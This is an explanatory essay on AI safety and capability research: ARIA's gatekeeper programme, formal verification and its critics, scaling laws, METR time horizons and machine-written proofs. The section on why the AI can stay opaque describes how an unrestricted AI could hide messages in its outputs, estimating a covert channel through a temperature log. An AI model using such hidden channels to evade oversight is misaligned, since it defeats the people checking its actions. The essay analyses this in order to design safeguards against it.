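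A high level on one scale can't make up for a low one on another. The storeroom proof was at level 10 for its verifier, since anyone can read it, but it still failed after the insulation. A developer could also use a trained simulator that nobody understands, which is a level 1 world model, and rigorously prove something about it that has little to do with reality.

Levels can also vary within one system. An engineer might describe a robot's sensors very rigorously and describe the people around it only loosely.

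### The gatekeeper

£59 million backs ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, which set out to build a "gatekeeper" between powerful AI and the world. As first planned, the work would go as follows:

1. Adapted versions of leading AI models help experts write the world model and the specification. People review every change, much as programmers review one another's code.
2. Developers train a controller for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid.
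3. Another adapted model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
4. A small program, which is itself formally verified, checks the proof. The controller goes into service only if the proof passes.

It is often hard to prove in advance that a neural controller will always behave well, so Dalrymple included another option, in which the gatekeeper checks each action before it happens. The gatekeeper allows an action only if a simple backup controller could very likely still return the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over.

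In the storeroom, this check would allow the AI four times its earlier power. Suppose the AI may now change the temperature by up to 2 degrees a minute, and the backup does nothing, which shrinks any deviation by a tenth. When the room is 4 degrees too warm, the AI proposes 1.8 degrees of heating. That would give 3.6 + 1.8 = 5.4, which is over the 5-degree limit, so the gatekeeper blocks the proposal and the deviation falls to 3.6. When the room is 3 degrees too cold, the same proposal gives −2.7 + 1.8 = −0.9, so the gatekeeper allows it. The room stays within 5 degrees in both cases, but this still assumes that the coefficient is 0.9.

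Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The field had to be one that scientists already understand and that small disturbances don't make unpredictable. The programme has since changed course, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still describes the original aim as a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers.

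In 2026 several research teams designed gatekeepers for software agents, whose "world" is mostly a set of records and permitted commands. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agent has to attach a proof to each tool call, and a call without a valid proof doesn't run. For the invoice assistant, the proof would show that a payment keeps the total within the approved order.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a gatekeeper that accepts actions only in a fixed formal grammar, not in free-form language. A solver then checks whether the logical conditions describing the current state, the proposed action and the safety rules can all hold together. If they can, the action passes. Passing shows only that the action is safe for at least one way of filling in the unknowns, so it guarantees safety only when the state and the action leave nothing relevant unknown.

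### Why the AI can stay opaque

Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, another member of the group, had made the basic argument in *Provably safe systems* (2023), a year before the framework appeared. They argued that because no system, however intelligent, can prove something false, people could require even inscrutable AI to supply safety proofs for its recommendations, and could check them without knowing whether the AI shared human goals. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking it to confirming that it is a needle, which is much easier. They write that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people need to understand that code but not the proof or the AI that found it.

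Chess shows how this differs from Conjecture's approach, which would require someone to explain good play. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are far simpler than any good strategy. A person who knows only the rules can check that every move is legal, whoever or whatever chose it. They suspect that, similarly, it is often easier to write a readable model of a situation than a readable program that handles it well, but they regard this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by field.

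People still have to understand a good deal under this approach, including the world model, the specification and the checker. The proof also covers only what the specification mentions, so an opaque AI could obey every safety rule and still do something nobody thought to forbid, such as hiding messages in its outputs. In the original storeroom design, if the AI has to choose u in steps of a tenth of a degree, it has eleven settings. It could use them to send about three and a half bits a minute, or roughly 600 characters a day, to anyone who reads the temperature log.

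Nora Ammann, also one of the seventeen, proposed a remedy in early 2025. Her *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* suggests also requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI could then send at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. Most practical jobs have many acceptable solutions, so her fallback, limiting how much information the AI's choice among them can carry, is probably more useful.

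### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* is one of the most detailed critiques of the approach. He points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. His example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to check the lander's onboard computer design for bugs, but no proof covered the landing itself. By one analysis he cites, software accounted for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

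Dickson thought advocates were promising a 0% failure rate in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that this was unfair to the framework, because its specifications can include probabilities of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro sometimes write in the stronger terms Dickson had in mind, so part of the dispute is about which supporters he was answering.

The objection still applies to a modest probability if the model behind it is wrong. Ammann answers that a model has to be accurate but doesn't have to be exact. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. The looser storeroom model works this way. But if a model is very loose, almost no action can be proved safe. If an engineer knows so little about a room that the coefficient might be 1, no fixed amount of heating is provably safe.

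In a bolder reply, in the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro wrote that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers' models rest on it. One commenter argued that engineers mostly use approximations fitted to a particular problem, often by experiment. Another agreed with Omohundro about the theory, but thought that direct simulations from quarks could handle only about two nuclear particles, whereas an oxygen nucleus has sixteen. Turning known physical laws into a model that a verifier can use would evidently take much more work.

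Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general answers. The first is that any plan for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people examine them. This seems right, although it doesn't make the assumptions true. The second is that an AI has to predict the world well to carry out a dangerous plan, so if dangerous AI is possible, good enough world models must be possible too. This argument is weaker, because a verifier has to account for every plan that might work, not just the one an attacker needs.

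They also want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to the backup when they diverge. In the insulated storeroom, the model predicts that a deviation of 4 degrees will fall to 3.6 with no heating, but it falls only to 3.8. An ordinary thermometer could detect that difference. If the deviation starts at half a degree, the difference is 0.025 degrees and would be easy to miss. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, liked the monitoring but said it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. His complaint about the word "guaranteed" is fair, but the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks for that.

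In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said of the whole approach that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather list what could go wrong and ask directly why each failure would or wouldn't happen.

### Can anyone define harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues admit that some specifications are very hard to write. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a developer would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of what people might do with the advice. An easily measured stand-in for harm may work in normal situations but fail once a capable AI optimises for it.

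Proponents' main reply to the difficulty of writing specifications is to specify less. Engineers can require that a car not hit anything, for example, without exactly defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody can do. AI can also help by proposing specifications and finding cases in which two of them conflict. Proponents note that other approaches to AI safety generally require formally defined goals as well.

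Supporters have narrowed their claims about machines that make DNA in response to criticism. One of the framework's examples is an AI that verifies, for each requested sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Hatfield-Dodds said that a similar proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson noted that in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered twenty minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, while a human body has trillions of cells.

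Ammann replied that simulating a body is unnecessary. A laboratory could compare each protein a virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus in, it can't infect anyone. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would miss sequences that do harm in other ways, such as by producing a toxin.

Omohundro retreated further, writing that he and Tegmark had never meant a machine to judge which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of them, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make a sequence that isn't on the list. That is much easier to specify, and it leaves the board to decide which sequences are harmful.

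Software has the same difficulty. One commenter on Dickson's post could easily imagine a proof that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but couldn't see how to specify that a program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. That specification would have to cover everything in the outside world that the program might damage.

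Ammann concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and secure software. Hatfield-Dodds found this frustrating. He replied that advocates mean well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but write about needing rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they argue for the work's importance. His criticism is strong because many of the most widely used AI products work in natural language.

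### Can anyone find the proofs?

Hatfield-Dodds's first objection was that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees but says the framework doesn't need proofs about the model itself, because a gatekeeper checks what the model proposes. Other researchers are working on verifying the networks themselves.

Proof also has mathematical limits. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, and the same holds for many safety properties. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains why a particular program may still have a safety proof, although some safe programs have no such proof in a given formal system. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that beyond a certain level of complexity, no fixed verifier can certify every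 acceptable case.

Omohundro answers that nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems with a proof in mind. A gatekeeper also refuses any action it can't prove safe, so the limits on verification make it less useful but not less safe, at least where a backup can take over without causing harm.

In his comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro cited several experts' prediction that AI would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. AI has since gone well beyond that, settling famous open problems. Dickson had already granted that AI would probably help with proofs, but he expected the greatest difficulties to come earlier, in writing the world model and the specification. Progress in proving theorems has made that objection more important, because a faster prover doesn't correct a world model that omits the storeroom's new insulation.

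*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas and says verifiable world models are still challenging to build. In his reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration that proved him wrong. A defender answered that the framework had been published less than a year earlier and that several funded projects would test it. The gatekeepers of 2026 are a partial answer, but they guard software agents, whose surroundings are much easier to describe than a power grid or a human body.

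## The case for scaling and tracking scores

Conjecture wanted people to write down the steps of good reasoning, and Dalrymple and colleagues wanted them to write down how the world behaves. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers who build human knowledge into their systems keep losing to those who let computers search and learn. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding actions that turn out well. His essay is the standard statement of the case for scaling.

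### Sutton's argument

During a research project of two or three years, a team has a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so the quickest way to improve a program is to add what people already know about the problem. But the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. If it halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years. A method that can use the extra computation then overtakes one that relies on its designers' knowledge.

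Sutton's first case is chess, where most researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game. They were dismayed when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching vast numbers of positions. They said brute force wasn't a general strategy and wasn't how people played. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, but programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves made that effort irrelevant.

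In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants that used hidden Markov models, which estimate from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and performed better. Early computer vision programs looked for edges, cylinders or other features that people had chosen. Modern networks learn their own features and keep only a few built-in assumptions.

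Sutton finds the same sequence in all four fields. Researchers build in knowledge, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, partly because the added knowledge makes a method more complicated and less able to use more computation. The breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which relies on computation instead of built-in knowledge. For example, an invoice reader with 300 handwritten rules about where suppliers print their totals would probably beat a small network trained on 500 invoices. With five million invoices, the network could learn layouts that nobody had written a rule for, and adding the rules might only make it less accurate.

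Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only methods that let a system discover things, because the contents of minds are too complex to write down. This directly challenges Conjecture's plan to reproduce human reasoning. It matters less for a gatekeeper, which leaves the controller free to learn and needs people to describe only the world and the rules. The essay is also entirely about performance, and a method that outperforms the alternatives in every case Sutton describes can still produce a system that nobody can check.

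### Replies from Brooks and Nielsen

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that scaling still relies on human ingenuity, but in different places. People still design the network, choose how to train it and label the data. The networks that had made image recognition famous were convolutional, which means their designers had built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this for itself would take many times more computation.

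He also thought these networks lacked knowledge they needed. One network classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People avoid that mistake because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in different light.

Later work has partly answered the point about convolution. In 2020 a Google team cut images into patches and gave them to a Transformer, the type of network used in language models, which has far fewer assumptions about images built in. The Transformer did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images, and better after training on about 300 million. So convolution's built-in assumptions made up for a lot of missing data, but a developer with enough data could do without them.

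Brooks also called scaling unsustainable, because chips were improving more slowly, a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts while a brain uses 20, and only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. Developers have kept scaling so far, mostly by spending more. According to Kearns, the computation used to train language models has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since the Transformer appeared in 2017, compared with every five years before. Cheaper chips, Sutton's reason for expecting more computation, can explain only part of that growth.

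The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen questions Sutton's description of the chess case. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, but it evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many taken from expert knowledge. One feature concerned rooks blocked by a pawn that might soon capture something. Deep Blue's designers called it critically important in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen guesses that a self-taught program like AlphaZero, running on 1997 computers, would have lost badly to Deep Blue.

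Nielsen therefore objects to Sutton's claim that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective. "Ultimately" could mean in five years or in a hundred, and a company that needs an invoice assistant by spring can't plan around that. Nielsen also notes that nobody trains a network to be an operating system or a pocket calculator. He quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thought the lesson applied mostly where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This seems about right for the invoice assistant. Nobody can fully specify what makes a number on a scanned invoice the total, so learning is the better way to build the reader. The payment rule is one line of arithmetic, so a company would gain nothing by training a network to learn it.

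Sutton himself doesn't regard language models as a clear success for his argument. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He expected systems that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

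### Scaling laws

Sutton's essay offers no way to work out how much better a model will get with a given amount of extra computation. Scaling laws do this for one quantity, the loss. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the average loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because even a perfect predictor can't always know the next word. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. The team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4 and B at 410.7.

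The team used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table gives the formula's estimates for Chinchilla, for DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, and for a hypothetical model with twice Chinchilla's parameters and data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
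| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla doubled | 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1.89 |

Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so doubling both takes four times as much. This lowers the loss by less than 0.05. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token, so a typical p rises from about 14.4% to 15.1%. Doubling both again would lower the loss by even less.

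Chinchilla and Gopher took about the same computation to train. The formula implies that Gopher was too large for its data, and Chinchilla beat it on most benchmarks, scoring 67.5% against 60% on a large set of exam questions. This was a practical success because a developer could get a better model with the same computation by making it smaller and training it on more data.

Predictions far outside the fitted range are less reliable. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, re-estimated the constants from the original paper's charts and put E at about 1.82. Their constants give a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, close to the original estimate. But the two sets of constants give different estimates of how much further scaling could reduce the loss.

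### What the loss leaves out

The formula predicts average error on text like the training text. Kearns describes this as the original scope of scaling laws, and notes that AI research had broader aims. People who favour scaling reply that text on the internet records political arguments, mathematical reasoning and many other mental activities, so a model that predicts all of it better has to get better at modelling at least some of them.

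That is a good reason to expect wide improvement, but it doesn't show which abilities will improve. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1% to 100%. Its average loss falls by ln(100)/10,000, or about 0.0005, which is a hundredth of the gain from doubling Chinchilla. A developer watching the loss could easily miss the change, and the loss could also fall by the same amount without any improvement in arithmetic.

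The way people score an ability can also make steady progress look sudden. If a task takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes about 11% of such tasks, assuming the errors are independent. At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 95% it completes 60%.

Developers can sometimes forecast a particular ability by measuring it in small models. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. To do this, OpenAI had to measure the smaller models' success rates and fit a separate curve to them, because the loss alone wasn't enough to make the forecast.

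### After Chinchilla

The 2022 formula is out of date as a recipe for building a leading model. It finds the lowest loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, so a developer with millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer. In 2024, for example, Meta trained a model with eight billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

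The formula also has no term for reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily after pre-training. A model tries a programming problem many times, a computer tests each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward depends on whether the program works, so a model can improve a lot without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, to reinforcement learning. The method is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

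Developers can also use more computation when the model is in use, which they call inference compute, by having it write out long working before it answers or try several approaches. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs models on its own collection of benchmarks. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Anthropic's model scores 65 at its highest setting, against a median of 40 for comparable models. The model wrote 275 million tokens, against a median of 72.8 million, and each task took about 44 minutes and cost $26.54. Readers can now tell little about a model's efficiency from its score unless they also know the budget, because the same trained weights can score higher with more running time.

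Both changes fit Sutton's essay well, since learning and search are the two methods he thought could make use of unlimited computation. They aren't quite the learning from experience he wanted, because developers still start from a model trained on human writing.

### Why developers track scores

A developer can't learn from the loss what a model can do, so somebody has to try the model on tasks. The same tasks can test systems built in different ways, such as a speech recogniser based on phonetics and one based on statistics. According to Kearns, DARPA adopted this way of measuring progress in the late 1980s by having competing teams work on common data. In Sutton's cases, too, a contest settled the argument between camps that disagreed about almost everything else.

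A benchmark also requires no theory of the ability it tests, such as an explanation of how a clerk recognises a supplier from a crumpled receipt. A company can run two assistants on its old invoices overnight and buy the one that makes fewer mistakes. A developer who changes the training data can use the same test to check by the next morning whether the change helped. Writing a specification for "reads invoices correctly" is slower, and nobody has managed to write specifications for most of what language models do.

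Conjecture is right that a benchmark can't locate a fault the way a unit test can. People who rely on benchmarks accept this because they want to know which of two models is better, and because they can often fix a weakness without finding its cause, by training the model on more examples of the tasks it does badly.

Single benchmarks have faults such as contamination and wrong answer keys. They also stop distinguishing good models from better ones once every new model scores 98%. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index are attempts to measure progress over a longer period than one benchmark can cover.

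### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

To measure it, METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the successful attempts. A model then tries each task about six to eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

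P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Suppose h is two hours and k is 1. The model would then complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon would be half an hour.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. The human times are closer to those of a new employee or freelancer than to those of somebody who knows the project. A model's success rate on a single task near its 50% horizon can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about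 a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By early 2026, METR's longest tasks were too short to measure the best models reliably. In January, METR (2026) had expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. It then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too low, as described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

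*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measure in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

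Growth has sped up since reinforcement learning became a large part of training. ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimates in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, and that the doubling time fell to around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Greenblatt had thought the large increases in reinforcement learning might produce a sudden jump, but saw only somewhat faster progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up too much of the computing budget for developers to keep increasing its share. November's figure shows no slowdown yet.

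The rate of growth is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR (2026) had found in March that correcting one error in its curve-fitting cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

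The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. This makes recent growth somewhat more impressive than earlier growth.

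All of this concerns tasks much like METR's, which are mainly in software and mostly have answers a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, its staff judged none of the results useful. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those on the benchmark.

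### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI approaches the problem by pooling scores instead of lengthening the tasks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a single scale built from nearly 40 benchmarks. The method is item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. Each model gets one number, C, for its capability. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, d, and a slope, s. The expected score is then

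1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

and a computer looks for the values of C, d and s that best match all the known scores at once. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixed two points on it, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one 150, both with a slope of 0.1. A model at 160 should score about 95% on the easy one and 73% on the hard one. A model at 170 should score about 98% and 88%. The hard benchmark separates the two models by 15 points, and the easy one by only 3. As long as some models have taken both, the hard benchmark can replace the easy one and scores will stay on the same scale. This also means a model doesn't have to take every test, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the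 method, points out. Anthropic has used a version of the index in its risk evaluations.

The two fixed points are 20 index points and 14 months apart, a pace of about 17 points a year. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard expected of an employee.

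Using the index means assuming that one number can summarise a model. If a developer improves a model's coding but not its reading of invoices, C still goes up, and a company that uses the model to read invoices can't tell from C that the model is no better at that task.

### Does structure around a model lose its value?

If Sutton is right, the code that engineers write around a model to help it should matter less as models improve. Coding agents are a good place to test this, because developers have run both simple and elaborate ones on the same problems.

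In 2024 a team at Princeton built SWE-agent, which gave a model special commands for viewing, searching and editing files. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18% of 300 real software bugs with these commands and 11% with only an ordinary command line. In mid-2025 the same group released a version with about 100 lines of code that offered only the command line. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fixed about 65% of a different set of 500 bugs, compared with about 67% for the full version. The full version's advantage shrank from seven points to about two. The two comparisons used different bugs and different versions of the software, but the drop is large and in the direction Sutton would expect. It is also consistent with the small gain that Benchek and colleagues got from a harness designed for accounting.

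A case from December 2025 is harder to interpret. The start-up Poetiq put Google's Gemini 3 Pro inside a program that had it propose, test and revise its answers. The combination solved 54% of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, while the model alone had solved 31%. Within about a week, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro also scored 54%, without Poetiq's program and at roughly half the cost per puzzle. This is the pattern Sutton describes. But Poetiq then put a GPT-5.2 model into the same program and reported about 75%, although on the benchmark's public puzzles, which aren't the ones in the official test. A program that general may keep raising the scores of new models, perhaps because it is itself a kind of search.

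Some engineers would say that structure mattered more than ever in 2025. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of that year's improvement in practical coding came from two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and complains that METR doesn't test them. METR now lists both among the harnesses it chooses from. The post relies on engineers' experience rather than a controlled comparison. In its main example, from November 2025, Anthropic released a new model and a major update to Claude Code at about the same time, so it is hard to know which of them helped.

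None of these comparisons covers structure meant to limit a model. The special commands in SWE-agent made up for things GPT-4 Turbo did badly, so a better model had less use for them. The invoice assistant's payment rule caps what a mistake or fraud can cost. A model that read invoices better would make fewer mistakes, but the company would still want the cap, and would probably want it more if it let the assistant pay larger bills.

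## The case for having large models write machine-checked software

A model that writes software can also write a proof that the software meets its specification, and a small checking program can then accept or reject the proof. People who favour this approach see scaling and verification as compatible. They want to use the most capable models available to search for code and proofs, while trusting only the specification and the checker.

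In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) says that writing proofs is one of the best uses for a language model. It doesn't matter if the model produces nonsense, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He also thinks AI makes proofs more necessary, and he would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it.

### How a model and a checker divide the work

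People write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program with a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. The main results of 2026 use Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). Each is built around a kernel, a fairly small piece of code that applies the rules of logic.

For the invoice assistant's payment rule, the work would go roughly like this:

1. A person writes or approves the specification, which requires that payments never exceed the approved order.
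2. The model writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification.
3. The kernel checks the proof. If a step doesn't follow, the proof assistant reports where the proof failed.
4. The model uses the report to change the code or the proof, and repeats this until the kernel accepts the result.

With a checker, a model can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 50 chance of producing a valid proof. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and the checker can identify it. Without a checker, a company that asked for 100 answers would get about two good ones and wouldn't know which. Repeated attempts with a checker therefore produce more proofs as computation increases, and Sutton recommends methods that scale in this way.

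### What a proof used to cost

The usual example of how much work it used to take to prove software correct is seL4, an operating system kernel. This kind of kernel decides which programs may use which memory and devices, and is different from the kernel of a proof assistant. In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of code, and proving it correct took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann calculates that each line of code took 23 lines of proof and half a day's work. At that rate, proving the 1.1 million lines of OpenAI's coding agent Codex correct would take about 2,500 person-years.

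Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write machine-checked proofs of software. For most software, bugs cost less than a proof would, and users rather than developers bear much of the cost of those bugs.

DARPA still considered proofs worth the effort for military vehicles. In the 2010s it ran a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which put verified software on drones and other vehicles and hired skilled attackers to try to break in. The 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis for ARIA cites HACMS as evidence that the approach works in principle. Verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. In a test on Boeing's Little Bird helicopter, the attackers had six weeks and started with control of one part of the onboard software, but they couldn't reach the flight controls.

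These tests cover only the attacks that somebody tried, but they are still good evidence because few real intruders would start with so much access. The engineers didn't verify all the software on board. They relied on the verified kernel to keep the unverified software away from the critical parts, so HACMS is evidence for modular construction as well as for proof.

### ARIA changes course

ARIA's original gatekeeper plan needed AI that could help write world models and find proofs, and the agency meant to pay a specialised team to develop it. ARIA called off the selection of that team in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements were consistent with this. He now expected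 many of the abilities the team was meant to develop to arrive anyway. He already thought ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, so when a colleague suggested stopping at once, he quickly agreed.

In the May 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis, issued under programme director Nora Ammann, ARIA moved £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's funding, from training specialised models to verification tools. These include languages for describing many kinds of system, databases where many AI agents can work on proofs at once, and ways for people to review specifications.

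ARIA also made cybersecurity the first application. Dalrymple's leading idea in the interview was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their signals over dedicated wires and now often send them over the internet, where AI lets more people mount sophisticated attacks. He said work on information technology also gives quicker feedback, which matters more if AI is about to change society.

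The decision supports Sutton on one point, because a funder committed to mathematical proof concluded that general models would learn to write proofs faster than a team it paid to specialise in them. But this was a forecast, and the two approaches can't be compared because nobody built the specialised system.

ARIA still saw a need for specifications as models scaled. It spent more on the tools for writing and checking them, which it didn't expect general models to supply. Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would use these tools to train their next models, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests.

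The change was also partly a retreat from ARIA's original aim, an international consensus on gatekeepers. By 2026 ARIA thought a timely consensus had become less likely, and it turned to making society more resilient instead. For example, a verified firewall may protect a waterworks from an attacker who uses AI, but it doesn't restrict what AI systems do elsewhere.

### A textbook translated from one proof language to another

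Early coding agents needed close supervision to write proofs. An engineer at Galois, a formal methods company, found that Claude Code could complete many complex steps but still needed a human "project manager", according to the company's *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a project that needed much less help. The company, which develops AI for verification, had models translate all 1,276 statements of the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean and prove each translation correct. The statements include definitions and small programs as well as theorems.

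Writing 1,276 specifications by hand would have defeated the purpose. But the specification for a translation is always that the new version must be equivalent to the old one, so Theorem's engineers wrote a program that reads a piece of Rocq and generates its specification. A model then writes the Lean version, other software converts it back into Rocq, and the model proves that the result is equivalent to the original.

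Ordinary logical equivalence was too weak a test, because any two true statements are equivalent. A model could have translated "this compiler is correct" as "1 = 1" and proved the two equivalent. Theorem therefore required the two statements to match in structure, piece by piece.

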